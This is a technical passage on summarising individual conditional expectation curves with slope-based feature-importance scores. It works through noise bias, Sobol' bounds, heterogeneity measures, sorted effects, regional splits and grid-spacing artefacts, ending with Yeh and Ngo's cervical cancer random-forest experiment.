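For the three people, A is 2 and M is 1/3, so P is 7/6 and N is 5/6. The slopes give the same values directly, since the upward ones (2, 2 and 3) sum to 7, the downward ones sum to 5 in size, and there are six slopes in all. For x2, P and N are both 2.5. If x3 were above zero for three quarters of the observations, M would be 2.5, P would be 3.75 and N would be 1.25. Multiplying P and N by the feature's standard deviation splits the ICE feature impact into an upward and a downward part.

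This makes the advice about reading μ and μ* together more precise. All the effects share a sign only if A equals the absolute value of M. When A is larger, some effects have the opposite sign, even if both values are high. With A = 5 and M = 4, for example, N is 0.5, so a tenth of the total movement goes the other way.

P and N measure how much predictions rise and fall, which can differ greatly from how many people's predictions rise and fall. Suppose a feature raises the prediction by 1 per unit for nine people out of ten and lowers it by 9 per unit for the tenth. Then A is 1.8, M is 0, and P and N are both 0.9, so the split looks even although 90% of the curves rise. Reporting the share of negative slopes, here 10%, would prevent this misunderstanding.

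### What a lost sign costs in the depression trial

In the depression trial that Goldstein and colleagues reanalysed, the direction of a slope matters more than its size. The outcome is the score on the Hamilton scale after 15 weeks, where lower is better. The feature is 0 for cognitive therapy and 1 for the drug, so each patient's ICE curve has a single slope, the predicted score on the drug minus the predicted score on therapy. These slopes run from −3 to +3 points, almost a fifth of the range of scores in the data, but they nearly cancel out in the PDP. Similarly, an earlier analysis with a linear model had found no statistically significant difference between the treatments.

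A curve with one slope can't both rise and fall, so all of the cancellation happens between patients. Married patients mostly have positive slopes, meaning better predicted results on therapy, and unmarried patients mostly have negative ones.

Goldstein and colleagues did not calculate a mean absolute slope for the trial. If it were 1.5 points and half of the patients received each treatment, the feature's standard deviation would be 0.5 and its ICE feature impact would be 0.75. This would at least correct the impression from the PDP that the choice of treatment makes no difference. But the impact would also be 0.75 in a model where the drug was better by 1.5 points for every patient, or in one where therapy was, and a doctor would act differently in each of these cases.

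The signed mean slope distinguishes these cases, since it is about 0 in the trial, −1.5 if the drug is always better and +1.5 if therapy is always better. When it is 0, P and N are both 0.75. If everyone started on therapy and only the patients with a lower predicted score on the drug switched to it, the average predicted score would fall by N, or 0.75 points. If everyone started on the drug and the other patients switched to therapy, the average would fall by P.

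Neither the signed mean nor the mean absolute slope over all patients shows which patients to switch. To find out, the analyst has to already suspect that marital status matters and calculate the signed mean separately for married and unmarried patients. The mean absolute slope doesn't help here, because it could well be the same in both groups.

Those 0.75 points are also suspect because a flexible model with 37 other features and 156 patients will produce some differences between patients by chance. Goldstein and colleagues' lineup test suggests that the variation as a whole is more than noise, but it doesn't show that each patient's predicted difference is accurate. Averaging absolute values prevents the chance errors from cancelling, as they would tend to do in a signed average.

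### Noise adds up

Suppose a feature has no real effect, but the fitted model has picked up random slopes for it, which follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The average absolute slope is then

2 × ∫₀^∞ s · (1 / (τ√(2π))) · e^(−s²/(2τ²)) ds = τ·√(2/π) ≈ 0.8τ

The factor of 2 is there because negative slopes contribute as much as positive ones. An irrelevant feature therefore gets a score of about 0.8τ times its standard deviation, although the score for the real relationship would be zero.

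Averaging over more slopes doesn't remove this floor. With 10,000 independent random slopes and τ = 1, the signed mean will usually lie within 0.02 of zero, but the mean absolute slope will be very close to 0.80. The floor falls only if τ falls, for example because the model learns from more data or is less flexible.

Researchers who combine the results of many studies know this problem well. Calsbeek and McPeek (2016), commenting on a reanalysis of studies of natural selection, describe the upward bias in averages of absolute values as well understood. *Magnitude Matters*, a guide to such analyses, gives the same formula for the case where the true effect is zero. It says that a naive average of absolute effects will nearly always suggest an effect, even when there is none, and that the usual error margins don't apply because absolute values have a skewed distribution. For ICE slopes, checking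 whether an interval around the score includes zero therefore doesn't test whether the feature is relevant, because the score can't go below zero.

The bias is largest for weak effects. If every slope equals a true value plus normal noise with τ = 1, the mean absolute slope is as follows.

| True slope | Mean absolute slope | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
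| 2 | 2.02 | 0.02 |

When the true slope is at least twice the noise, few slopes have the wrong sign and taking absolute values changes little. In the top two rows, a real effect of 0.5 is barely distinguishable from no effect. The ranking can even be wrong when noise differs between features. For example, a feature with a steady slope of 0.5 and no noise would score below an irrelevant feature with τ = 1. The top of a ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the bottom, so the score is better for choosing which plots to inspect first than for deciding which features to discard.

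Noise also makes the comparison between the score and its signed version less reliable. Pure noise gives a signed mean near zero, a clearly positive mean absolute slope, and P and N both about 0.4τ. The variable x2 in the three-variable function shows the same pattern. In the depression trial, if every predicted difference were noise, the model would still predict an average improvement of 0.4τ from matching patients to treatments, but the true improvement would be zero.

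Whether this is a bias depends on what the score is for. Yeh and Ngo define it as a description of the fitted model, so a high score is correct if the model's predictions fluctuate as the feature changes. A bank that wants to know how its credit model will treat applicants should count those fluctuations, whatever caused them. The 0.8τ is an error only when someone uses the score as evidence about the world, or about what a model trained on other data would do.

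An analyst can find the floor for a particular feature by shuffling that feature's column in the training data, refitting the model and calculating the score again. Shuffling breaks any link with the outcome, so repeating this a few dozen times shows what scores the feature gets when it is irrelevant. The analyst can also refit the model on many resampled versions of the data and average each person's slope at each step across the refitted models before taking the absolute value. This partly cancels noise from the fitting but keeps real differences between people. The resampled data sets overlap heavily, however, so errors that come from the original sample remain in all of them. Both approaches multiply the amount of computation, which is already large.

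### Squaring the slopes instead

Squaring the slopes also removes their minus signs. The mean squared slope, which Kucherenko and Iooss write as ν, equals μ² plus the squared standard deviation of the slopes, so it can be calculated from Morris's two original numbers. For A, B and C, the squares are 4, 4, 1, 1, 9 and 9, and ν is 4.67. Its square root, 2.16, is in the same units as the mean absolute slope, which is 2. The square root of ν is never smaller than the mean absolute slope.

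The main attraction of ν is a guarantee about variance. The total Sobol' index is the usual measure of how much of the output's variance depends on a given feature, either by itself or through interactions. Campolongo and colleagues' definition of the index translates directly into ICE curves if the features are independent of one another. The index is then the variance of the predictions along each curve, averaged over all the curves and divided by the total variance of the output, V. If the index is near zero, fixing the feature at any value would hardly change how much the output varies.

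The index is expensive to estimate, but slopes put a limit on it, because a curve can't stray far from its own average without being steep somewhere. For a feature spread evenly between a and b, the variance along a curve is at most (b − a)²/π² times the curve's mean squared slope. Half a cosine wave reaches this limit exactly. On the interval from 0 to 1, cos(πx) has a variance of 1/2 and a mean squared slope of π²/2. Averaging over the curves and dividing by V gives the bound that Kucherenko and Iooss report:

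total Sobol' index ≤ ((b − a)² / π²) × ν / V

For a normally distributed feature, the feature's variance replaces (b − a)²/π².

We can apply the bound to the three-variable function, where V is 8.35 and every feature runs from −1 to 1, which makes the constant 4/π², or 0.405. For x1, ν is 0.04 and the bound is 0.0019, so x1 accounts for at most 0.2% of the variance and can be ignored. For x2, ν is 25 and the bound is 1.21, which is uninformative because a share can't be larger than 1. The actual shares are 0.0016 for x1 and 0.998 for x2. Both bounds are too high by a factor of 1.22. Kucherenko and Song (2016) derive this factor in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices* for any function that is linear in the feature of interest.

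The gap can be much larger when the curves turn. For a g-function with eight inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss find a bound of 3.83 for the most influential input, whose actual share is 0.79. For the four least influential inputs, the bound is 0.0005 and the actual share is about 0.0001. A small ν therefore proves that a feature matters little, but a feature with a large ν may matter a lot or a little. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, the ripple 0.1·sin(20πx) has a ν of 19.7 and a variance of 0.005, while a straight line of slope 2 has a ν of 4 and a variance of 0.333. The mean absolute slope also ranks them the wrong way round, at 4 for the ripple and 2 for the line.

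The bound is loose partly because it treats slopes at every feature value alike. A rise in the middle of the range separates one half of the values from the other, while a rise near the end separates only a few from the rest and so adds less variance. Kucherenko and Song give a second bound that puts more weight on slopes near the middle and is exact for functions that are linear in the feature. Heredia, Joulin and Roustant (2024), in *On One Dimensional Weighted Poincaré Inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, extend this idea by fitting the weights to the feature's distribution or to the estimated shape of its effect. In a simulation of flooding, their weighted bounds were clearly closer to the true shares than the unweighted bounds. Weights also make a bound possible for some features with very heavy tails, for which the unweighted version fails.

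A small mean absolute slope gives weaker assurance than a small ν, because a few very steep stretches can make ν large while barely changing the mean. Kucherenko and Iooss note that ν is at most the mean absolute slope times a constant. That constant can be the steepest slope anywhere on the curves, so an analyst who wants a guarantee from the mean absolute slope also needs to know the steepest slope.

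These bounds also require curves without jumps. The derivative with respect to x3 is zero everywhere except at the jump, so a calculation from exact derivatives would give 0 for both ν and the bound. Yet x3 is involved in 99.8% of the variance, as is x2. (The two shares add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction between x2 and x3.) The predictions of random forests and boosted trees change only in jumps, so the guarantee doesn't cover the kind of model that Yeh and Ngo use for their main example.

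Computing slopes between neighboring grid points captures the jump, but it makes the mean squared slope depend on the grid spacing. On an evenly spaced grid with gaps of size h, each curve for x3 has a slope of 10·x2/h across one gap and zero across the others. Halving h doubles that slope and halves the fraction of gaps where it occurs, so the mean absolute slope stays the same but the mean squared slope doubles.

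| Gap between grid values | Mean absolute slope for x3 | Square root of ν for x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 12.9 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 40.8 |

If the slopes were squared instead, x3 would overtake x2, whose value is 5 on any grid, and the gap between them would grow without limit as the grid became finer. This is a strong argument for using absolute values with tree-based models, at least when the grid is evenly spaced.

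Campolongo and colleagues considered squares but preferred absolute values because they are less sensitive to extremes. If 99 slopes are 1 and the hundredth is 100, the mean absolute slope is 1.99 and the root mean square is 10.05. A feature with a constant slope of 3 would rank above this one on absolute values and far below it on squares. The single slope of 100 still nearly doubles the mean absolute slope, though, and a slope of 10,000 would raise it to about 101. The median absolute slope would be 1 in either case, but it would also be 1 if 49 of the 100 slopes were enormous and the rest were 1.

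## What averaging over people and feature values hides

If every slope in an ICE plot is upward or flat, taking absolute values leaves the score unchanged and loses no information about direction. But the score is still an average over all the people and all the grid steps, and very different sets of slopes can have the same average. To simplify the arithmetic, the feature in the examples below has a standard deviation of 1, so the score equals the mean absolute slope.

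### Different models, same score

Suppose two models set loan interest rates for the same 100 borrowers. In the first, each unit increase in a feature adds 0.5 percentage points to every borrower's rate. In the second, it adds 10 points to the rates of five borrowers and leaves the other 95 unchanged. The mean absolute slope is 0.5 in both models, because the slopes sum to 50 across the 100 borrowers either way.

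A milder version of this problem appears in a random forest that Goldstein and colleagues trained to predict diabetes in 332 Pima Indians. One feature is the thickness of the skin over the triceps, a stand-in for obesity. As thickness increases, the predicted risk stays flat for many people but climbs steeply for others. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn about the same problem in summary plots of SHAP values, where a feature that matters little on average may be critical for a small group of patients.

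Averaging along the grid hides where the prediction changes. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 10 in steps of 1. In one model, everyone's prediction rises by 0.1 at each step. In another, everyone's prediction is 0 for feature values up to 5 and 1 from 6 onward. The ten absolute slopes add up to 1 in both models, so the mean absolute slope is 0.1 in both.

If a curve never falls and the grid is evenly spaced, the curve's shape between its two ends has no effect on its average absolute slope. If the gap between grid values is h, the slopes add up to (last prediction − first prediction) / h, since each prediction in between is added once and subtracted once. Dividing by the number of steps gives the total rise divided by the feature's range.

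Averaging the slopes hides the curve's shape, which can be what a doctor most needs to know. In the heart-disease model that Padmanabhan and colleagues use, one feature measures how far part of the heart's electrical trace drops during exercise. Predicted risk rises gradually until the drop reaches about 2 millimetres, climbs steeply after that, and levels off at about 0.7 beyond 3 millimetres. A steady rise to the same level over the same range would have the same average slope, but it would not show that risk climbs fastest for patients between 2 and 3 millimetres.

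If a curve reverses direction, its mean absolute slope on an evenly spaced grid is the total size of its rises and falls divided by the feature's range. Rises and falls add to the score even when they cancel each other out, which is why the ripple in the previous section scored higher than the straight line.

The score also doesn't show which other features a feature's effect depends on. In the three-variable function, the slope for x2 is +5 or −5 depending on x3. If it depended on x1 instead, half of the slopes would still be +5 and half −5, so the score for x2 would be based on the same mean absolute slope of 5.

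### Measuring the spread of the slopes

Yeh and Ngo supplement the score with two measures of how much the slopes vary. For heterogeneity, they calculate the standard deviation of the slopes across people at each step of the grid, then average over the steps. For non-linearity, they calculate the standard deviation of the slopes along each person's curve, then average over the people. With sᵢₖ for the slope of person i's curve at step k, the formulas are

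heterogeneity = σ / (m − 1) × Σₖ SDᵢ(sᵢₖ)

non-linearity = σ / n × Σᵢ SDₖ(sᵢₖ)

SDᵢ is the standard deviation across people, and SDₖ is the standard deviation along a curve. (Yeh and Ngo's printed formulas also count the lowest grid value, which has no slope, so they divide heterogeneity by m. On a long grid the difference is negligible.)

Heterogeneity is, apart from the factor σ, the average height of the curve in the panel that Goldstein and colleagues draw below their derivative plots. Heterogeneity is zero when the feature doesn't interact with any other, and non-linearity is zero when every ICE curve is a straight line. Palar and colleagues also report a variance across the curves alongside the average importance.

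The four sets of curves from the previous section that all had a mean absolute slope of 1 are a good test. The results below use the grid −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and leave out σ.

| Curves | Mean absolute slope | Heterogeneity | Non-linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| x for everyone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x for half, −x for half | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x² for everyone | 1 | 0 | 1.12 |
| x² for half, −x² for half | 1 | 1 | 1.12 |

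On a very fine grid, the slopes of x² are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and their standard deviation is 4/√12, or about 1.15. The two measures separate all four cases, which the score and its signed version could not, and they also separate the examples without downward slopes. Heterogeneity is 0 when all 100 people have a slope of 0.5, and 2.18 when five people have a slope of 10. Non-linearity is 0 for the ramp and 0.3 for the threshold.

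However, a standard deviation is itself an average, and it is easy to construct models that agree on all three numbers.

| One model | Another model | Mean absolute slope | Heterogeneity | Non-linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1 for half, −1 for half | Slope 2 for half, 0 for half | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slope 1.9 for a tenth, 0.9 for the rest | Slope 0.1 for a tenth, 1.1 for the rest | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
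| Five steps of −1, then five of +1, for everyone | Ten steps alternating between −1 and +1, for everyone | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, one model moves people's predictions in opposite directions, and the other moves them in the same direction by different amounts. High heterogeneity is therefore not evidence that a feature helps some people and harms others, although the signed mean slope does distinguish these two models (0 against 1). In the middle row, the feature's effect on the unusual tenth of the population is about twice the usual effect in one model and almost zero in the other. In the bottom row, the prediction falls by 5 and recovers in one model, and jitters by 1 in the other. The signed mean slope can't distinguish the two models in the middle row or the bottom row.

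Heterogeneity also mixes differences in how much people's predictions change with differences in where along the feature they change. Suppose ten people each have a threshold where their prediction jumps by 1, and each person's threshold is at a different one of the ten steps. At every step, one person has a slope of 1 and nine have a slope of 0, so heterogeneity is 0.3. If all ten had the same threshold, heterogeneity would be 0, even though each person's prediction would still rise by 1 in total.

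### Acidity and alcohol in white wine

A model of wine quality shows how much these numbers leave out. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a small neural network to data on 5,000 Portuguese white wines. It used 11 chemical measurements to predict each wine's median score from three blind tasters, on a scale of 1 to 10. The most interesting measurement was pH, which is lower in more acidic wines.

The PDP for pH rises in nearly a straight line, so on average the model predicts higher scores for less acidic wines. The ICE curves for high-alcohol wines also have mostly positive slopes, but those for low-alcohol wines have mostly negative slopes, and many of them fall at low pH before turning upwards. Goldstein and colleagues discount the upturn because the data contain no low-alcohol wines there, and they suspect that the network has carried over the trend from the stronger wines. Moving pH from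 its minimum to its maximum changes predicted scores by roughly 40% of the range of scores in the data.

A mean absolute slope would show that pH affects the predictions, and a heterogeneity measure would show that its effect varies between wines. Neither would show that alcohol is involved in this variation, or that the slopes differ most at low pH and become more alike as pH increases, which the panel of standard deviations does show. A winemaker would need both facts to use the model.

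Goldstein and colleagues found the role of alcohol by colouring the curves. With 11 features, this method takes at most ten plots per feature, but it works poorly when several features jointly determine the slope. The reports described below replace some of this visual search with calculation, and they differ in which of the lost details they recover.

### Quantiles and sorted effects

The simplest addition to the score is a list of quantiles of the slopes. If everyone has a slope of 0.5, every quantile is 0.5. If five people in a hundred have a slope of 10 and the rest have a slope of 0, the score is still 0.5, but the median and the 90th percentile are 0 and the 99th percentile is 10. If the slopes keep their signs, the quantiles also show direction. The 10th percentile is −1 when half the slopes are 1 and half are −1, and it is 0 when half are 2 and half are 0.

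The analyst can take quantiles of all the slopes pooled together or of each person's average slope. Pooling is convenient, but it confuses a few sensitive people with a narrow range of feature values where everyone is sensitive. Suppose the grid has 20 steps. In one model, 5% of people have a slope of 10 at every step and the rest have flat curves. In another, everyone has a slope of 10 at the same single step and a flat curve elsewhere. In both models, 5% of the pooled slopes are 10 and the rest are 0, so every quantile is the same. The quantiles of the per-person averages differ, because those averages are 0 or 10 in the first model and 0.5 for everyone in the second.

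*Beyond Additive Decompositions* argues more generally that no summary follows automatically from a set of ICE curves, so anyone who wants one has to choose an aggregation, such as quantiles or bands of variance, and justify it. This applies equally to the mean absolute slope.

Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and Luo (2015), in *The Sorted Effects Method*, proposed reporting quantiles of the effects that economists usually average. They calculate each person's effect at that person's actual feature values, then sort the effects. For a continuous feature, each effect is the slope of one ICE curve at one point, as in the average marginal effect. For a yes-or-no feature, each ICE curve has one slope, so the sorted effects are the quantiles of those slopes.

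Their main example is the gap between women's and men's wages in the United States, estimated from survey data on 32,523 full-time workers in 2015. The model allows the gap to vary with education, experience, occupation, industry and other characteristics, and it has 332 coefficients, far too many to interpret one by one. It estimates that women earn about 20% less on average than men with the same characteristics. The sorted effects range from about 40% less to 6.5% more, so the average hides the small advantage that the model predicts for some women.

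The quantiles alone don't show who these women are, so Chernozhukov and colleagues compare the 10% of women with the largest gaps to the 10% with the smallest. For this they use a version of the model that also lets the gap differ between high and low earners with the same characteristics.

| Characteristic | Largest gaps | Smallest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 87% | 28% |
| Never married | 4% | 52% |
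| Average potential experience | 26 years | 13 years |
| Sales or office job | 42% | 19% |
| Managerial or professional job | 38% | 67% |

All five differences remain statistically significant after a correction for testing every characteristic in the comparison at once, but the difference in average wages between the two groups does not.

The same comparison would work for the three-variable function. If we sort the observations by their slope for x2, the half with a slope of +5 has an average x3 of about 0.5, and the other half has an average of about −0.5. The averages of x1 are about the same. The comparison correctly identifies x3, but a column merely correlated with x3 would also differ between the halves. In the wage data, women with more experience are also likely to be older and so more likely to have married, and a table of averages can't separate the two influences.

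*SortedEffects* (Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) provides software for both steps in R. An analyst with a set of ICE curves needs little more than a sort and a table of group averages. It is harder to tell how much of the range in slopes is real and how much is estimation error. Suppose everyone's true slope is 0.5, but the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates would then be −0.78 and 1.78, and the feature would appear to help most people and harm many.

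Chernozhukov and colleagues address this by refitting the model 500 times with random weights on the observations. They use the results to draw confidence bands around the sorted effects and correct for bias, which they expect to be worst at the extremes. Their theory requires effects that change smoothly from person to person and are not flat over any region. A random forest's predictions change in jumps, so the guarantees do not apply to it.

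### From the average slope to the steepest

Instead of listing quantiles, an analyst can change the kind of average. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, use the power mean of the absolute derivatives at the observed data points:

M(α) = ((|s₁|^α + |s₂|^α + … + |s_N|^α) / N)^(1/α)

M(α) is the ordinary mean of the absolute slopes at α = 1 and their root mean square at α = 2. As α increases, the steepest slopes count for more, and M(α) approaches the largest absolute slope. The two models with equal scores at α = 1 have different values of M(α) for any α above 1.

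| α | Slope 0.5 for everyone | Slope 10 for five people in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.73 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 8.29 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 10 |

Pizarroso and colleagues plot M(α) against α for every feature, usually up to α = 16, along with the maximum. They recommend checking this plot before discarding features. If the maximum is low, the feature is unimportant everywhere in the data and the analyst can drop it. If the curve starts low and climbs, the feature may matter a great deal in some part of the data and should be examined further.

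Pizarroso and colleagues applied this to a neural network that predicts the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. Blood pressure ranked fifth among the features at low values of α but second by maximum sensitivity. Total cholesterol had a fairly high average but a nearly flat curve, and even age had a higher maximum. In a network for California house prices, latitude had the largest single sensitivity, although another feature had a higher average. They suggest that a small move north or south might cross from an expensive coastal block to a cheaper one.

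A steep slope does not guarantee a large effect, as their own artificial example shows. The function is

y = x1² + 2·x2 + 0.1·∛x3

and all the features follow a standard normal distribution. On average x3 has a tiny slope, about 0.08, compared with a constant 2 for x2. But the cube root becomes vertical at zero, so M(α) for x3 climbs rapidly and overtakes x2. Pizarroso and colleagues present this as local importance that other methods miss, and write that changes in x3 near zero cause large changes in y.

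The slope for x3 is |x3|^(−2/3) / 30, which exceeds 2 only when x3 is within about 0.002 of zero, where about 0.2% of observations lie. Moving x3 across that whole range changes y by 0.026, whereas moving x2 by one unit changes y by 2. The maximum also depends on which observation falls closest to zero, so it would keep growing with more data. A high maximum is a reason to look at the plot, but it can easily occur when the feature has little effect on y.

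The power means also share the limitations of pooled quantiles. Pizarroso and colleagues show that M(α), taken over all values of α, carries the same information as the distribution of the absolute slopes. It leaves out sign, person and position, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell an interaction from a non-linear effect. They take a flat M(α) curve to mean that the feature has a linear effect and no interactions, which is correct for smooth functions. In the three-variable function, however, M(α) for x2 is 5 at every α because all the slopes are 5 in size, even though x2 has the strongest possible interaction with x3. For most readers, a histogram of the signed slopes would be more useful and no harder to produce.

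### Splitting the data into regions

None of these summaries searches for the feature behind the differences. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that does, called GADGET. It uses simple rules such as "alcohol above 11%" to divide the data into regions where the ICE curves have similar shapes.

GADGET first subtracts each ICE curve's own average from it, so that only its shape remains. At every grid value, it squares the distance between each centred curve and the average of the centred curves, then adds up the squares. The total measures how much the shapes differ. GADGET then tries every possible split on every candidate feature, calculates the total within each of the two resulting groups, and keeps the split for which the two totals have the smallest sum. It repeats this within each group until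 further splits reduce the total too little.

For x2 in the three-variable function, the centred curves are 5·x2 and −5·x2, which average to zero. On the grid −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, each person contributes 25 × (1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1) = 62.5. With 100 people, half on each side of x3 = 0, some candidate splits compare as follows.

| Split | Remaining differences in shape |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
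| x1 at 0 | 6,250 |
| x3 at 0.5 | 4,167 |
| x3 at 0 | 0 |

Splitting on x1 doesn't help, because both groups still contain equal numbers of rising and falling curves. Splitting on x3 at 0.5 produces a group of 25 people whose curves are all the same and a mixed group of 75. Only splitting on x3 at 0 makes the curves within each group identical. Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on a similar function, with slopes of 3 and −3, after fitting a neural network to 500 noisy observations. The method split on x3 at −0.003, and this single split removed 98.6% of the differences for the feature whose slope changes sign.

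The signed mean slope and the score are much easier to interpret within each region. For x2, the signed mean slope is +5 in one region and −5 in the other, and the score is 5 in both. The regions show the direction of the effect, which people it applies to, and which feature is responsible for the difference. The average curve in each region also shows where along the scale the effect lies. In a data set on bicycle rentals, for example, the effect of the hour of day has a different shape on working days and days off, and the PDP blends the two shapes into one that fits neither.

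Newer work builds the regions into the model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a model that adds up one curve per feature but can switch between a few versions of a curve depending on the other features. On the bicycle data, it has one curve for the hour with commuting peaks on working days and another with a broad midday peak on days off. Temperature gets separate curves by time of day because it matters during the day but barely at night. A single score for temperature would average over the hours and understate its daytime effect. Humidity doesn't interact with other features, so it keeps a single curve.

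To find the regions, the method first trains an ordinary black-box model and calculates the spread of its centred ICE curves. It accepts a split only if the split reduces the spread by more than 5%, and by default it allows up to four curves per feature. Across 24 data sets, the resulting models used about eight more curves than models with a single curve per feature, and they were never less accurate. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from these curves than from heat maps of feature pairs, which is some evidence that a few regional curves are a readable substitute for a full ICE plot.

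Regions also have drawbacks. The analyst has to decide when to stop splitting, and Herbinger and colleagues note that many small regions describe individuals better but are harder to interpret. With 100 features and four regions for each, the analyst would have 400 curves to inspect, which brings back the problem that Yeh and Ngo's score was supposed to solve. The method also can't identify the responsible feature if it isn't among the candidates.

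A search that considers one split at a time can miss features that act together. Suppose the slope for some feature is +1 when x3 and x4 have the same sign and −1 when they have different signs. Splitting at either x3 = 0 or x4 = 0 leaves an even mix of +1 and −1 slopes in both groups. Since neither split is an improvement, the search might stop, although splitting on one feature and then the other would separate the curves perfectly.

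Naming one feature as responsible is also partly a matter of convention. If the effect of x2 depends on x3, then the effect of x3 also depends on x2, and the curves for both features vary. The 2026 model drops one of the two splits when the other already accounts for the interaction.

Finally, a search over many possible splits will usually find one that helps a little, even in pure noise. Herbinger and colleagues guard against this by shuffling the outcomes, refitting the model and measuring the differences between ICE curves again. Repeating this many times shows how much each feature's curves differ when there is nothing to learn, and only features whose curves differ by more than this qualify for splitting. Each refitted model can be used for all the features, so the test takes less computation than shuffling each feature's column separately. But shuffling the outcomes also removes every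 feature's ordinary effect, so the test does not isolate interactions.

The lineup test that Goldstein and colleagues used keeps the ordinary effects, and in the wine data it gives reason for caution. A careful viewer could pick out the real pH plot, but the researchers concede that it would be easy to confuse with one of the plots from artificial data. Splitting the wines by alcohol into one group of mostly rising curves and one of mostly falling curves would therefore describe the fitted network well, but it would be weaker evidence that tasters prefer acidity in light wines and dislike it in strong ones.

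## When neighbouring feature values lie very close together

Yeh and Ngo take slopes between neighbouring distinct values in the data, and the gap between two of those values can be tiny. A trivial change in prediction across such a gap gives an enormous slope, which gets the same weight in the average as any other. This happened in Yeh and Ngo's main experiment and explains much of what they found.

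### How a gap magnifies a jump

On an evenly spaced grid, a curve's mean absolute slope is its total up-and-down movement divided by the feature's range. This fails on an uneven grid because a jump of size J across a gap d adds J/d to the sum of the slopes, however small d is. For example, if a feature has a range of 2, the grid has 100 intervals, and a curve is flat except for a single jump of 5, the mean absolute slope is 2.5 on an even grid but 0.05/d on an uneven grid where the jump crosses a gap d.

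| Calculation | Slope at the jump | Mean absolute slope |
|---|---|---|
| Exact derivative, away from the jump | not counted | 0 |
| Even grid, every gap 0.02 | 250 | 2.5 |
| Uneven grid, jump in a gap of 0.001 | 5,000 | 50 |

The curve is the same in every row. In general, a change in prediction counts more than it would on an even grid by a factor of the average gap divided by the gap it falls in. Here the average gap is 0.02, so the jump counts 20 times as much when it falls in a gap of 0.001.

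Closely spaced feature values cause little trouble for smooth ICE curves, because the change in prediction shrinks along with the gap. A straight line with a slope of 3, for example, has that slope across any gap. They do cause trouble for decision trees. A tree sorts rows by yes-or-no questions, such as whether age is above 41.5, and gives the same prediction to every row in the same final group. Its ICE curves are therefore flat, with jumps at the thresholds. A random forest averages many trees, so its curves have many smaller jumps.

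*ShadowVIMP*, a 2026 paper on selecting features with random forests, describes how a tree grows by repeatedly picking the split that leaves the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. This choice depends only on the order of the feature values, not the distances between them, so the prediction can jump as much across a gap of 0.001 as across a gap of 10.

Very narrow gaps are also common. If a feature's values fall at random over its range, about one gap in ten is narrower than a tenth of the average gap, and one in a hundred is narrower than a hundredth of it. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the average gap shrinks as fast as the narrow ones do. Rounding helps, since two different ages in whole years are at least one year apart. But a single unrounded value among the rounded ones is enough to create a very narrow gap again.

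Exact derivatives err in the opposite direction because they miss the jumps. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, therefore consider them unsuitable for trees, random forests and boosted trees.

### The cervical cancer experiment

Yeh and Ngo's main demonstration combines a tree-based model with nearly equal feature values. The data come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Cervical Cancer (Risk Factors)* (2017), which covers 858 patients at the Hospital Universitario de Caracas. Some patients declined to answer some questions because of privacy concerns. The dataset has 32 features, and the outcome is a biopsy result, which was positive for 55 patients.

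Yeh and Ngo trained a random forest of 500 trees with the software's other settings left at their defaults. They did not tune it for accuracy because they wanted to study interpretation. They then compared ICE feature impact with three other measures, rescaling each so that its scores summed to 100. Impact had a correlation of 0.35 with permutation importance, 0.36 with the forest's built-in importance and 0.17 with Tree SHAP. The built-in importance adds up how much the splits on a feature help to separate positive from negative cases in the training data. Tree SHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, is a fast way to calculate exact SHAP values for models made of trees.

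The last of these correlations, 0.17, is hard to interpret because the number of pregnancies has a Tree SHAP score of 0.0, although it scores 10.0 on built-in importance and 13.1 on permutation importance. A feature that matters so much for accuracy must change some predictions, so the average size of its SHAP values can't be close to zero. The most likely explanation is that Yeh and Ngo averaged the SHAP values over patients before removing the minus signs, which would let positive and negative values cancel. If so, the correlation is weak evidence of how impact relates to SHAP as analysts normally use it.

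The table gives the rescaled scores for six features.

| Feature | ICE feature impact | Built-in importance | Permutation importance | Tree SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first intercourse | 16.9 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 7.2 |
| Molluscum contagiosum | 9.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Pelvic inflammatory disease | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Hepatitis B | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Age | 3.4 | 17.8 | 13.3 | 11.3 |
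| Number of sexual partners | 1.0 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 6.3 |

Yeh and Ngo conclude that age and number of partners help the forest classify patients but do not change its predictions much. The rare infections do little for classification, since nearly everyone has a value of 0. But Yeh and Ngo write that these infections "contribute strongly to the model prediction" when the column's mean replaces a missing answer.

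They support this with the two measures of how the slopes vary, which they report without rescaling, along with the original scores.

| Feature | ICE feature impact, original scale | Heterogeneity | Non-linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first intercourse | 0.38 | 0.59 | 1.63 |
| Molluscum contagiosum | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Pelvic inflammatory disease | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Hepatitis B | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
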